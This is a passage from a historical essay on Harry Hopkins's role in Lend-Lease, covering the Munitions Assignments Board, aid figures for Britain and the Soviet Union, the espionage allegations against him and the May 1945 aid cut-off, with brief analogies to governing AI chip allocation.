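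Marshall objected that this was not his understanding. He wanted Hopkins to chair a munitions-only subcommittee of American Army, Navy and air officers and British representatives. Under Churchill's version, Hopkins would have presided over members of the Combined Chiefs, but under Marshall's he would have run a subcommittee that reported to them.

Hopkins then argued for the more modest position. He said the movement of tanks and aircraft was an operational problem and so belonged with the Chiefs. His subcommittee would only make recommendations, and the Chiefs could "alter them or throw them out" if they disliked them. Agencies below the Chiefs could still appeal to the President. Marshall added that weapons dominated strategy at that moment, so the same body should deal with both, and that Roosevelt or Churchill could overrule the Chiefs for treating a recommendation unfairly.

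The two leaders made sure that political considerations could still influence allocations. Churchill pointed out that as Minister of Defence he could give instructions to the British chiefs in London, who would pass them to their officers in Washington. Roosevelt said that one reason for a civilian chairman was to let Beaverbrook and people like him raise the political side of an allocation. When Beaverbrook asked whether such a matter would have to go to Washington, Roosevelt said it would.

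Churchill proposed a month's trial. He said the British were counting on large allocations and cared about the last 20% of munitions. Marshall replied that much more was at stake than the last 15 or 20%. Many American units had gone without full equipment so that their weapons could go where they were needed more urgently, and the Army planned to add new divisions with only about half their equipment. Roosevelt closed the discussion by saying, "We will call it a preliminary agreement and try it out that ..." Settling who would divide up the two countries' weapons took well under an hour, since the meeting also covered secure telephone lines and a possible landing in French North Africa before ending at 6:30.

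The appeal procedure mattered most for Hopkins. The George C. Marshall Foundation chapter credits him with suggesting it during the meeting, but in the minutes Roosevelt mentions it first. Under the agreement, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister*, the committees would "advise" on all assignments, and Roosevelt and Churchill would resolve any differences "in agreement". Hopkins had given up a board that reported directly to the President, but he kept the chair, and those who lost a decision could still appeal to Roosevelt, with whom Hopkins lived.

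### How the Munitions Assignments Board worked

The Washington Board first met on 31 January 1942. Three American and three British officers sat on it under Hopkins, and General Burns, who had run the Lend-Lease paperwork in 1941, headed its staff. The Board assigned everything the United States produced, while its counterpart in London, under Oliver Lyttelton, assigned British production. Together they dealt with about forty claimants. The arrangement began as a one-month trial and continued until the end of the war.

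A British request for anti-tank guns now went through many more steps than in 1941. According to Hall and Wrigley, the War Office in London sent its bid to the British Army's mission in Washington, which passed it to the War Department. The American body responsible for that kind of weapon considered it alongside the other bids. It then went to one of the Board's three committees, for ground, naval or air equipment. The Board itself gave formal approval, or arbitrated if the committee could not agree.

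Claimants competed for finished weapons by arguing their need, a process Hall and Wrigley compare to an auction. Even when the Americans had accepted a British order and put it into their production programme, delivery months later depended on the final assignment. For more than a year after Pearl Harbor, the Board made firm assignments for one month and tentative ones for the next two, because nobody could predict production or battlefield losses much further ahead. This made it hard for the British to plan their own production and shipping. If the weapons did not appear on time, the British were likely to lose the assignment altogether.

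The officers tried various remedies. The War Department began to take back equipment that a recipient had not shipped within 45 days, later extended to 60 and then 75. Under a deal made in late 1942, the Americans divided part of each month's expected output into blocks and gave each bidder a percentage of every block. They dropped this system in the spring of 1943 because it was too complicated, at a time when weapons were becoming more plentiful. These rules affected what Britain received and when, and soldiers and supply experts could work on them without Hopkins.

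The ground committee alone dealt with 449 American-made items in May 1942. The US Army was the only recipient of 228 of them, and the other 221 had to be shared. Hopkins, who chaired the Board and was often ill, could not have followed each item. Air assignments were more controversial and sometimes raised large questions of policy. Hall and Wrigley write that the Board had a civilian chairman as much to mediate between the three American services as between the Americans and the British. By their account, Hopkins used much of his authority in disputes among Americans.

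Officials above Hopkins settled some of the larger disputes. In 1942 American and British officials argued over whether Turkey should apply for weapons in London or Washington, and early in 1943 the Combined Chiefs gave the British responsibility for Turkish bids. Marshall had demanded this chain of command. Soviet supplies were mostly exempt from the competition because annual agreements fixed the quantities in advance and Roosevelt personally pressed for their delivery.

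### Hopkins or the committee chairmen?

Erlandson argues in Gropman that the chairmen of the ground, air and naval committees held the most important positions in practice, because they made the allocation decisions in their own fields. He singles out General Brehon Somervell, who headed the Army's supply organisation and chaired the ground committee. Somervell filled many Lend-Lease requests but clearly preferred to equip American forces first. Erlandson thinks aid kept rising mainly because American factories came to produce far more than American forces needed.

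The argument is convincing for ordinary assignments. The committee chairmen had the technical staff, saw the bids before the Board did, and could settle a request without Hopkins hearing of it. The events of early 1942 also support it. Some of Marshall's more isolationist officers regarded Hopkins as pro-British, yet a serious backlog of unfilled British requests built up in his first months as chairman. The US Army was short of nearly everything and wanted to equip itself first. If Hopkins had controlled the monthly division of weapons and favoured Britain as much as those officers believed, the backlog should have been smaller.

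Erlandson overstates Somervell's role, though, when he says that Somervell controlled the allocation of nearly all the military items made in the United States. That may be true of the number of different items, since his ground committee handled so many, but not of their value. A table in Erlandson's own chapter shows that aircraft and ships, which Somervell's committee didn't handle, made up about half the value of the Lend-Lease munitions that went to Britain and the Commonwealth.

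The British official historians give the civilian chairmen a larger role. Hall writes that the wartime boards expressed the principle of civilian rather than military control over supply, and notes that even the Munitions Assignments Board, which came under the Combined Chiefs, had civilian chairmen. This is hard to reconcile with Hopkins's statement to the White House meeting that the Chiefs had the right to throw out his recommendations. Hall is more convincing when he compares the boards' work to that of a steersman making innumerable small adjustments. Hall and Wrigley's description of Hopkins as a mediator is consistent with that comparison, and it gives him less power than control over allocations would.

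Hopkins's admirers claim much more for him. The Spectator (1948), reviewing Sherwood's biography, called him "the de facto Deputy President" and quoted Marshall's view that the country would never even vaguely appreciate Hopkins's service. David Roll's later biography also gives him a leading part in the alliance. But much of the evidence comes from diplomacy. An essay at the History News Network describes a night in London in April 1942 when Churchill threatened to resign over an American attempt to negotiate a settlement in India, and Hopkins calmed him down on his own initiative. Time's example of his "enormous influence" is a dispute in October 1944 over Roosevelt's messages to Churchill and Stalin about the Balkans. Both episodes suggest that Hopkins was willing to act without waiting for orders, but neither is evidence of how military equipment was allocated.

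Erlandson and the biographers are partly describing different kinds of decision. Somervell and the other committee chairmen had authority over thousands of ordinary assignments, while Hopkins had authority over a much smaller number of questions, such as who would sit on the Board and which quarrels Roosevelt needed to hear about. Hopkins could also influence appeals both as chairman of the Board and as an adviser to the President, who would hear them. The British had to get their guns through Somervell's committee every month, but they might need Hopkins only a few times a year, when the committee had refused them something essential.

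If a government set up a similar board for AI chips, technical staff would probably decide most cases, as they did on Hopkins's board. The government would have good reason to keep the board's chairman from also advising the President on appeals. Roosevelt could trust Hopkins with both jobs, but a company or country that lost its appeal would have no reason to think it had received a second opinion.

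### What the documents miss

Hopkins's work is best documented where he did it in front of other people. Historians can describe what Marshall said in the private talk on 14 January and how Hopkins answered, but the minutes of the conference that followed do not mention the resignation threat. Someone who read only those minutes would think the President had calmly presented a plan that his advisers supported.

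The final wording of the agreement came later that evening. The Office of the Historian's *Roosevelt–Churchill dinner meeting, evening* lists only Roosevelt, Churchill and Hopkins as present. Marshall, who had just won the argument over the Board, was not there. The record of the dinner is a memorandum Hopkins wrote the next day, which says that the two leaders settled the last details there and initialled the documents. *Memoranda of Agreement Between President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill*, also from the Office of the Historian, reports copies with Churchill's initials but none from that date with Roosevelt's. Its editors believe the texts grew out of Churchill's drafts, though no author is named on them. Apart from Hopkins's own note, there is little evidence of whether he influenced the text that evening.

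Other conversations are even less well documented. Roosevelt and Churchill discussed military questions on the evening of 23 December, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that meeting, nobody has found a record of what they said. An undated list in Hopkins's papers shows that he had dinner with them. These weeks were exceptional because Churchill was staying at the White House and staff officers took notes for much of the day. In the summer of 1941, when Hopkins's influence on allocations was probably at its height, most of his talks with Roosevelt would have had no third person present to mention them in a diary.

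The British histories make it hard to reconstruct which people in the British missions went to Hopkins for help, or how often it worked. Hall says in his preface that he used only British records, and the official series usually identifies British officials by post rather than by name. Official files in general probably understate Hopkins's part, because so much of it was talk. The main sources that fill the gap, his own papers and a biography by a friend, probably overstate it.

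Historians sometimes cannot tell which meeting produced a decision. On 2 January 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill met their shipping advisers at the White House, at about the time they decided to drastically increase the number of merchant ships the United States would build. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on this meeting says the editors found no official record and took the time and the names from Roosevelt's appointment calendar. In June 1963 the editors wrote to Vice Admiral Emory Land, who had run the American shipbuilding programme, to ask whether this meeting had produced the decision.

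## What the shipment figures show about the President's aims

Most of Hopkins's talks with Roosevelt went unrecorded, but officials counted the shipments. Their figures show that aid broadly followed the priorities Roosevelt announced, with Britain first and the Soviet Union receiving a growing share. But in 1942, when Roosevelt was pressing hardest for aid to the Soviet Union, shipments there fell well short of what he had promised. It is much harder to tell how much Hopkins contributed to either result.

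### What Roosevelt said he wanted

Roosevelt's first aim was to keep Britain fighting. In a radio broadcast of 29 December 1940, reprinted in Gropman, he warned that if Britain fell, the Axis powers would control the seas and could bring enormous forces against the Americas. He said the Europeans who were defending themselves wanted American weapons and were not asking Americans to fight for them.

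After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, his second aim was to keep the Soviet army fighting too. The United States and Britain promised Moscow supplies in a series of agreements called protocols, which listed exact quantities of each kind. The first ran from October 1941 to June 1942, and deliveries soon fell behind the promised amounts.

In March 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to find ships for the full protocol, whatever other shipping commitments they had. Hopkins told Averell Harriman in London that officials now had to complete the protocol "in preference to any other phase of our war program", in a message the State Department cabled as *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom* (Welles, 1942). The US Army was itself short of equipment at the time, three months after Pearl Harbor. In July, according to Coakley's US Army history, *The Persian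 Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, Roosevelt told his staff that the two governments must keep their promises to Russia for as long as delivery was possible.

### Who received the aid, and when

Hall gives the value of Lend-Lease aid up to August 1945, using calculations by R. G. D. Allen, the statistician of the British Supply Council in Washington.

| Recipient ($ million) | 1941 (from March) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 (to August) | Total |
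| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Commonwealth | 1,082 | 4,757 | 9,031 | 10,766 | 4,437 | 30,073 |
| Soviet Union | 20 | 1,376 | 2,436 | 4,074 | 2,764 | 10,670 |
| Other countries | – | – | – | – | – | 2,872 |
| All recipients | – | – | – | – | – | 43,615 |

The Commonwealth received 69% of the total and the Soviet Union 24%. About $27 billion of the Commonwealth's share went to the United Kingdom's account, and most of the rest to Australia and India. The Soviet Union's share of the two recipients' combined dollar total rose from 22% in 1942 to 38% in 1945.

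The final American accounts, which Gropman reprints, come to $50.2 billion, or $6.6 billion more than Hall's total. American officials never charged about $1.85 billion of the difference to any foreign government. It covered production facilities, goods that ended up with American agencies, and smaller items such as losses and administration. Another $632 million was for goods sent to American commanders to hand over to allied forces, an amount the reports to Congress had kept separate from the aid total. Differences in dates probably explain much of the remaining $4.1 billion. The American accounts run to June 1947, almost two years beyond Hall's, and according to a note on a chart of the yearly totals, 1945 includes some transfers from earlier years. None of these totals subtracts the roughly $7.8 billion of goods and services that the allies gave the United States in return.

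As aid to Britain grew, its makeup shifted from food towards munitions. Excluding petroleum, food fell from 29.1% of aid to the Commonwealth in 1941 to 9.5% in 1943, while munitions rose from 31.7% to 70.3%. The value of food shipments still almost tripled over those two years, but the value of munitions shipments grew about nineteenfold.

Lend-Lease weapons can't have done much to keep Britain fighting in 1941, because so few arrived. They made up 2.4% of the Commonwealth's munitions that year. Britain got American munitions worth about four times as much from contracts it paid for in cash. Leaving out ships, more than half of the Lend-Lease munitions went to the Middle East and other places outside the United Kingdom.

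Food was more urgent. The White House told Congress in 1944 that the first shipments reached England when its warehouses were almost empty. Stettinius (1943), in *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*, put American food at about 10% of Britain's supply by volume, but considerably more of its protein and vitamins. In 1941 the United States helped Britain mainly with food, weapons from the older cash contracts, and the assurance that more supplies would come when Britain ran out of dollars. Lend-Lease weapons came later, and by 1944 they made up 27% of the Commonwealth's munitions.

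The allies also received some weapons that American units could have used. In 1942 they received about a third of the tanks and combat planes made in the United States, either under Lend-Lease or for cash. By June 1944, 41% of all American tanks had gone to Lend-Lease, but only 15% of munitions overall.

### The Soviet shortfall

At first, most aid to the Soviet Union was military. According to Stettinius's figures, military items made up 72% of the goods transferred to the Soviet Union by the end of 1942, compared with 37% for the United Kingdom. Large food shipments to the Soviet Union began only at the very end of that year.

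Erlandson reprints the number of planes, tanks and vehicles that left for the Soviet Union.

| Exports to the Soviet Union | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planes | 150 | 2,500 | 5,150 |
| Tanks | 180 | 3,000 | 920 |
| Motor vehicles | 8,300 | 79,000 | 144,400 |

By the end of the war the Soviet Union had received 11,450 planes, 7,172 tanks and 433,000 trucks. Erlandson presents the figures to 1943 as an enormous increase in the most critical supplies, and says that by the end of that year the United States was meeting virtually all Soviet needs. That fits the figures for planes and trucks, but tank exports fell by more than two-thirds in 1943. The Soviet government may have wanted fewer tanks. According to the history site Not Even Past, the Red Army's best tanks came overwhelmingly from Soviet factories, while it came to depend on Lend-Lease for transport and communications.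 The export figures alone don't show whether Moscow asked for fewer tanks or Washington refused to send them.

The early shortfall came partly from unrealistic hopes. The first Soviet request for armour plate was for more than American mills would produce in two years, and American negotiators assumed that tank makers could double their output in a year. The War Department was also reluctant to give up equipment. But by the spring of 1942 the United States had found both supplies and ships, and the hardest problem was getting them to the Soviet Union.

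The shortest route ran around Norway, and the Germans had barely attacked it during the winter. By the end of March 1942, all but one of the 110 ships that had used it had got through. The attacks then became much heavier. American planners expected 107 ships to join the northern convoys in May, but the British decided they could protect only three convoys every two months, each of 25 to 35 ships. Fifty-seven ships left Iceland in May, and nine never arrived. Convoy PQ-17 left at the end of June with 33 merchant ships and lost 22 to German attacks. Churchill then suspended the convoys.

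The main alternative route for weapons was by sea round Africa to the Persian Gulf, then north across Iran. After the first trouble in the north, shipping officials diverted twelve ships there in May and planned twelve more for June. Hopkins wanted to add another eight a month if the Gulf could handle them. Colonel Don Shingler, who headed the American mission in Iran, replied that the ports could not take twenty ships a month until the end of October. Even then, Iran's roads and railway could carry away only 78,000 of the 120,000 tons those ships would bring.

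He was right to worry. In June the United States shipped 91,000 long tons of Soviet aid to the Gulf. In August, when those cargoes were arriving, the Iranian railway carried 12,440 tons of supplies for the Soviet Union, and trucks took some of the rest. Hopkins could influence where a ship went, but the cargo did not help the Soviet army while it sat on a dock. An official who allocated AI chips could make the same mistake by sending them to data centres that did not yet have power.

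Roosevelt ordered that the protocol be put before everything else, but this route did not get the men needed to build it up. The mission in Iran had asked for more than 25,000 service troops. In February 1942 the War Department allotted it 6,950, and could send only 654 of them before September. From April to July the top American priority was building up forces in Britain for an invasion of Europe. On 1 July there were just over 1,000 Americans working in Iran, most of them civilians.

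A direct line to Hopkins did eventually help. On 13 July Harriman cabled him to recommend that the US Army take over the railway in the British-controlled part of Iran. Roosevelt proposed this to Churchill three days later, and Churchill told Hopkins informally that he agreed. Staff officers then needed about two months to work out what the job required and who would be in charge.

### A small office that relied on large departments

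The Office of Lend-Lease Administration was tiny for a programme of this size, with fewer than 600 staff in January 1943. Administrative expenses came to $39.3 million in the final accounts, or about 0.08% of the $50.2 billion total.

These numbers understate what Lend-Lease cost to run, because other departments did most of the work. By the end of 1942 officials had allocated $16.7 billion from the money Congress voted directly for Lend-Lease. The War Department was responsible for spending $6.0 billion of it, the Navy $3.2 billion and the Department of Agriculture $3.0 billion. The Treasury and the shipping agencies handled nearly all the rest. Stettinius told Congress that his office would have needed "many, many thousands of people" to do the job alone. The 0.08% presumably leaves out most of the pay of officers and clerks in those departments. A government that set up an equally small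 office for AI compute would need equally capable departments behind it.

Erlandson defends the arrangement by distinguishing effectiveness, which means accomplishing the mission, from efficiency, which means saving resources. He argues that putting effectiveness first suited the United States in 1941, because it had great wealth but little time to save its allies. A bureaucracy large enough to prevent waste would have taken too long to build. He concludes that Lend-Lease was highly effective and calls it "minimalist bureaucracy at its finest".

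This is a sensible way to judge a wartime programme, but it makes the low administrative costs, which Erlandson also cites, largely irrelevant. Low costs are evidence of a narrow kind of efficiency, while effectiveness depends on whether the right goods arrived in time.

The shipments to Britain mostly served the President's aims. Lend-Lease got food moving in 1941 and let Britain plan for weapons it could not have paid for. Much less aid reached the Soviet Union in time to help stop the German advance. According to Not Even Past, 85% of the supplies sent there arrived after the beginning of 1943, when the battle of Stalingrad was ending and eventual Soviet victory seemed assured. Hall similarly finds that 87% of the aid to the Soviet Union, by value, came after 1942. Erlandson accepts that the early aid may have helped the Soviet Union more psychologically than materially. The later aid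 was still valuable because the Red Army needed hundreds of thousands of trucks for its offensives.

Erlandson also says that no reason for the Soviet shortfall seems directly related to organisational failure in the Lend-Lease administration. Coakley, however, blames part of the delay in Iran on confused responsibilities and the lack of a coordinated plan. Britain controlled the area, the Americans were there to assist, and neither government gave the work enough priority. Both accounts could be true, since Stettinius's office did not run the ports. But a small, flexible organisation depends on somebody else to plan the difficult parts, and until the autumn of 1942 nobody had both the authority and the resources to do that in Iran. Erlandson's verdict therefore looks too generous for the Soviet programme, though not for the British one.

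### What the figures cannot prove

Rising shipments are weak evidence that anyone was allocating skilfully, because American factories were also producing more. Hall puts Lend-Lease munitions for the Commonwealth at $2.4 billion in 1942 and $6.7 billion in 1944. Over the same period, American munitions output grew from $32.0 billion to $57.7 billion. If the Commonwealth had kept the same share of output, its munitions would still have risen to about $4.3 billion. The remaining $2.4 billion of the 1944 total came from a larger share, which might reflect a decision to favour the allies, or only that American forces had by then met more of their own needs.

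The delay between orders and deliveries makes it even harder to isolate Hopkins's effect. By the end of 1941 officials had allocated $11.3 billion of Lend-Lease money, but the allies had received only $1.2 billion of aid. Much of the aid Hopkins helped to arrange that year therefore arrived after others had taken over most of the work of assigning aid. The delivery of a plane in 1943 might reflect his advice in 1941, the decisions of the officers who assigned it when it was finished, or both.

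We also can't compare Lend-Lease with a version run by a cabinet committee, because there wasn't one. A committee might have moved more slowly in the spring of 1941, as Roosevelt evidently feared, but it might also have included someone who asked about Iranian railways before the ships sailed. Deliveries grew much faster after the Munitions Assignments Board began work in 1942, but so did American production, and the United States was by then at war. The increase is therefore very weak evidence about whether one adviser or a board does the job better.

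Even if the shipments had matched Roosevelt's wishes exactly, that would not show that the weapons went where they did the most good. Showing that would require estimating what the same tank would have achieved in Egypt, in Russia or with an American division in training. Stettinius wrote that 1,000 planes and 500 medium tanks sent to the British in Egypt between February and November 1942, together with American air squadrons, gave the allies a decisive edge there. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, a fairly small shipment made a large difference. About 3,000 tanks left for the Soviet Union in the same year, and the totals don't show whether some of them would have been more useful in Egypt.

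Following the President's wishes closely was sometimes wasteful. In April 1942, a month after his order to find ships for the full protocol, 63 ships left American ports for north Russia. The convoys could not take them all, and many of the ships' cargoes ended up on British docks.

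## Disputed cases: Soviet aid, loyalty and dependence on one person

The Soviet aid programme caused some of the bitterest quarrels over Lend-Lease, and after Hopkins died some critics accused him of having worked for Moscow. The evidence for that charge is very thin. The criticism of the programme is stronger, but most of it applies to Roosevelt, who chose to ask for nothing in return and kept to that choice while Hopkins was ill. The fair complaint against the arrangement under Hopkins is that it let Soviet requests through without the proof of need that other allies had to give.

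### Soviet aid without conditions

Coakley writes that no other Lend-Lease commitment set fixed quantities as the Soviet protocols did. Each protocol had a clause excusing the suppliers if the war made delivery impossible, but in practice they could drop a commitment only if Moscow agreed.

Recipients other than the Soviet Union had to justify their requests. According to the historian Leon Martel, officials divided those requests into military and non-military goods and sent each kind through its own series of departments. The Soviet programme had a separate structure that "largely overrode" this procedure. Minkova (2018), in *Lend-Lease in early post-war Soviet-American relations*, writes that Roosevelt supervised the programme through the President's Soviet Protocol Committee, which Hopkins headed, and that officials accepted Soviet requests unconditionally. She also says the United States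 met those requests in full from early 1942, which can't be right, because deliveries that year fell far behind the promises.

Congress had some say in whether to aid the Soviet Union. In October 1941 the House rejected, by 217 votes to 162, an amendment that would have denied the country new Lend-Lease money. Members did not vote on whether to ask for anything in return.

The War Department resisted sending aid to the Soviet Union early on. In August 1941, when Moscow was still paying cash, Roosevelt complained to his cabinet that officials were giving the Russians the run-around. Reluctance certainly caused some of the delay, but Coakley's account offers a good defence of the Army. In 1941 and 1942, weapons sent to the Soviet Union left fewer for American units that were still training and for hard-pressed British troops in the Middle East, so officers who hesitated were doing their job.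 The White House was too ready to make promises. In 1942, with the northern convoys already in trouble, Roosevelt and his advisers offered 4.4 million short tons for the next protocol year, about three times what the first protocol had delivered. They based the offer on shipping estimates that Coakley calls tenuous.

By 1943 the Soviet Union was no longer close to defeat, and some Army planners wanted something in return for aid. *British-American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the Army's official history, quotes a planning committee that in January favoured full aid "provided--and provided only--that Russia cooperates with us". In March General Thomas Handy suggested to Marshall that the Army consider reducing Soviet aid and using the equipment to open a second front. That spring some Army and Navy officers proposed a modest condition for the third aid protocol: American attachés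 in the Soviet Union should have the same rights to visit and get information as Soviet attachés had in the United States. Marshall advised the Joint Chiefs against it because he thought helping the Soviet Union as much as possible came first. White House policy also barred officials from using Lend-Lease to bargain, and the protocol went ahead without the condition.

In Moscow the dispute centred on Colonel Philip Faymonville, who had been the first American military attaché there in the 1930s and returned during the war to handle Lend-Lease. He reported directly to the White House, worked independently of the embassy and the new attaché, and refused to trade supplies for military information. This left colleagues who wanted to bargain with nothing to offer, and many of them thought him far too friendly to the Soviet government. In his defence, he had judged the Red Army's strength accurately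 before the war, and he was now carrying out the President's policy.

In March 1943 Admiral William Standley, the ambassador, objected publicly, telling American reporters in Moscow that the Soviet authorities were hiding the scale of American help from their own people. Asked about the frankness of admirals, Roosevelt replied that they were sometimes too frank and sometimes not frank enough, according to TIME. The newspaper Izvestia soon printed Stettinius's summaries of American aid, Moscow radio read similar material slowly enough for stenographers to take it down, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington called the supplies an enormous help. Standley's complaint had won a concession without any threat to the supplies, which suggests that the White House could have asked for more than it did. But publicity was easy for Stalin to grant, and he might still have refused to share military information.

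Washington withdrew both Faymonville and the attaché in 1943 and put General John Deane in charge of a combined military mission. Deane's memoir, *The Strange Alliance*, was as critical of the Soviet government as Standley had been. Time's review of it, *Books*, reports his view that the Russians acted as allies only when it suited them. According to Minkova, Washington learned in 1944 that some Lend-Lease equipment was standing idle or had disappeared. Moscow was also selling or giving away Lend-Lease goods, or goods just like them, including sugar and tyres in Iran and trucks in Poland. The Soviet government answered that its agreement did not forbid exporting similar goods.

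Roosevelt heard these objections, so Hopkins's private channel does not deserve most of the blame. Standley warned the President repeatedly. Early in 1943 Marshall told the American commander in the Persian Gulf to write monthly reports, which Marshall could forward to Roosevelt, on any difficulties with the British or the Russians. In September 1944 Averell Harriman, by then ambassador in Moscow, told Hopkins of his own concerns about Soviet behaviour. Roosevelt kept his policy because he believed that generous aid would lead to friendly relations after the war.

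Bargaining might not have worked anyway. In February 1943 the British Chiefs of Staff decided to end what they saw as one-sided military dealings with Moscow, and sent a new general to seek a more equal relationship. The British soon went back to accepting an unequal one because other military concerns mattered more.

Officials could have checked Soviet requests without bargaining over them, though, and the special channel did harm by letting the requests skip such checks. In the summer of 1945 the Soviet government had to show for the first time that it needed what it asked for. Minkova reports that it requested 570,000 tons of supplies for the war against Japan and that the War Department approved 185,000. American attitudes to Moscow had hardened by then, so we can't infer from the size of the cut how much waste earlier lists contained. But a committee that asked routine questions in 1943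 or 1944 would probably have turned some requests down, and Roosevelt could have allowed this without giving up his rule against bargaining. A government could likewise require a favoured buyer of AI chips to show what it needs them for without asking for political concessions.

### The charge that Hopkins worked for Moscow

Until the 1990s the case against Hopkins's loyalty rested almost entirely on the policies he supported. Some later accusers still rely heavily on them. American Thinker's *FDR's Traitor?* (2013) quotes M. Stanton Evans and Herbert Romerstein, who list Hopkins's pro-Soviet activities in their book *Stalin's Secret Agents* and conclude that he was "a zealous advocate for Stalin". Haynes and Klehr (2013), two historians of Soviet espionage, reply that an official can hold foolish or even dangerous views about foreign policy without being anybody's agent. They do not admire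 Hopkins's judgement, which makes their defence of his loyalty more convincing.

In 1995 and 1996 the US government released the Venona messages, wartime Soviet cables that American codebreakers had partly deciphered. In a cable of 29 May 1943, the Soviet intelligence officer Iskhak Akhmerov passed on information from a source code-named "19", who had talked with Roosevelt and Churchill during their conference in Washington that month. The historian Eduard Mark used attendance records to narrow the candidates to four, and concluded in 1998 that only Hopkins fitted.

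Haynes and Klehr doubted this even before they had a better candidate. Records of social events were unreliable, so Mark could not be sure that he had every name. Source 19 also reported, apparently as news, that Roosevelt was not telling Vice President Henry Wallace about important military decisions. Hopkins would have known that long before.

Alexander Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive settled the matter by identifying 19 as Laurence Duggan, a State Department official and friend of Wallace. Vassiliev had been allowed to see the files and copied more than 1,100 pages of extracts and summaries. Soviet intelligence had recruited Duggan in 1935, and he kept the cover name until August 1944. Haynes and Klehr published the identification in 2009, and Mark told colleagues that year that he accepted it. Evans and Romerstein, and later Diana West in *American Betrayal*, still named Hopkins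 as 19 without addressing Vassiliev's notes.

The other main piece of evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain. He recalled a lecture in the 1960s in which Akhmerov described Hopkins as the most important Soviet wartime agent in the United States. Gordievsky was recalling the lecture some twenty years after hearing it, and the events Akhmerov described were already some twenty years old at the time. Gordievsky never saw a document supporting the story, and he came to think that Hopkins had helped Soviet intelligence without knowing it.

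Hopkins did one thing that looks bad. In 1943 he told the Soviet ambassador that the FBI had observed a Soviet diplomat meeting secretly with an American Communist official. The diplomat was a senior Soviet intelligence officer. Haynes and Klehr call the warning reckless, but they think it counts against the charge of spying, because an agent would have told his intelligence contact instead. The KGB and the ambassador both wanted to keep the embassy's diplomacy separate from intelligence work. The argument is reasonable, though a careless agent might have ignored that rule. Haynes and Klehr also cite similar behaviour by Stettinius, who in late 1944 persuaded Roosevelt to return captured Soviet code material to Moscow as a gesture of goodwill.

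Haynes and Klehr don't completely rule out a secret link, but they find no convincing evidence for one. Other specialists have disagreed about details but also doubted that Hopkins was a spy. Christopher Andrew, who wrote a history based on another collection of KGB files, accepted Mark's identification of 19 but thought the cable described back-channel diplomacy.

Settling who source 19 was took more than half a century and depended on KGB records becoming available. A member of Congress who distrusted Hopkins in 1943 could not have judged his loyalty from his decisions, because a spy and a sincere believer in Roosevelt's policy would have approved many of the same shipments. Roosevelt's trust in Hopkins would not have reassured anyone who also doubted Roosevelt's judgement. An official in charge of AI chips could be required to disclose his investments and meetings, but that would not reveal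 a hidden allegiance. It would help more to record the reasons for each decision and have somebody outside his office examine them, so that the safety of the arrangement did not depend on knowing where his loyalties lay.

### Hopkins's illnesses and the cut of May 1945

Hopkins left the White House at the end of 1943 and was ill for most of the first half of 1944. He recovered enough to accompany Roosevelt to the Yalta conference in February 1945, but the two were never quite as close again.

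Soviet aid did not falter while Hopkins was away, which suggests that it didn't depend on his daily attention. He was absent for about half of the third protocol's term, which ran from mid-1943 to mid-1944, but according to Minkova, shipments exceeded the planned volume by 30%. By then the protocols, though rigid, gave the departments written quantities, and the departments knew that the President wanted the goods delivered.

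Planning for the end of the war went worse. In 1944 Harriman tried to add a clause to the fourth protocol that would change its effect if Germany fell. Roosevelt refused, and in September he told the departments not to act alone on Lend-Lease. He approved talks on supplying industrial equipment on credit after the fighting ended, but the Americans wanted interest of 2% to 3% while the Soviets offered 0.5%, and the talks ended in March 1945. When Roosevelt died on 12 April, there was no agreed plan for winding down Soviet aid. Hopkins (1945), then a hospital patient in Minnesota, telegraphed Stalin the next day that Russia had "lost her greatest friend in America".

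On 11 May, three days after Germany's surrender, Joseph Grew, the Acting Secretary of State, and Leo Crowley, whose agency now ran Lend-Lease, took a memorandum to Truman. Under it, the United States would keep sending supplies for the expected Soviet war against Japan and for partly delivered industrial plants, but would cut off most other supplies "immediately as far as physically practicable". Truman later wrote that he signed it without reading it, and called this his "first bad experience in the problem of delegating authority". Grew claimed that he and Crowley had wanted to make sure the President understood what he was approving.

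The next morning a subcommittee of the President's Protocol Committee, the body Hopkins had headed, argued about what the phrase required. Crowley's officials wanted the strictest reading and won. They stopped the loading of ships bound for the Soviet Union and other allies and recalled vessels already at sea. Harriman had helped prepare the new policy but was shocked by how they applied it. According to the head of the Soviet purchasing commission, Washington cancelled these orders the same day. The Soviet leaders had nevertheless got the impression that Truman was using aid to pressure them.

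Crowley had a case. *Lend-Lease Hold Up* (1945), a report in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, quotes him calling Lend-Lease "purely an instrument for the running of the war". Roosevelt's administration had repeatedly promised Congress that it would stop supplies after the fighting in Europe ended. American officials had also warned Moscow. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet commissar for foreign trade, admitted to Harriman in June that he had known the aid might end but had not expected it to end so suddenly. Truman told reporters on 23 May that aid would continue until the protocol lapsed on 30 June, according to the Evening Post's *Lend-Lease for Russia* (1945).

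Truman sent Hopkins to Moscow to repair relations. Harriman had suggested the trip, according to Truman's diary, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945). Hopkins apologised to Stalin for what he called a technical misunderstanding by one government agency. In an account published by the State Department, Hopkins reported Stalin's complaint that the American attitude had cooled once Germany's defeat was clear. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, Harriman (1945) relayed Mikoyan's request that Washington stop diverting industrial equipment that the Soviet government had ordered. The undelivered orders came to about $330 million.

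Hopkins could reassure Stalin, but he no longer had much control over what the United States would send. In June, Crowley (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by the Foreign Economic Administrator (Crowley) to the Secretary of State* that it was his own responsibility to decide whether Lend-Lease funds should pay for the items in a new Soviet request.

Historians do not attribute the sudden cut to Hopkins's absence. Minkova mainly blames Truman, but also criticises Roosevelt for failing to persuade Congress that some aid should continue after the war in Europe. *After Yalta*, a review that also discusses George Herring's history of Soviet aid, agrees with his emphasis on poor planning and bureaucratic confusion. Hopkins might have noticed the dangerous phrase in the memorandum. But Harriman knew the programme well and did not prevent the mistake, so an experienced adviser was not a reliable safeguard.

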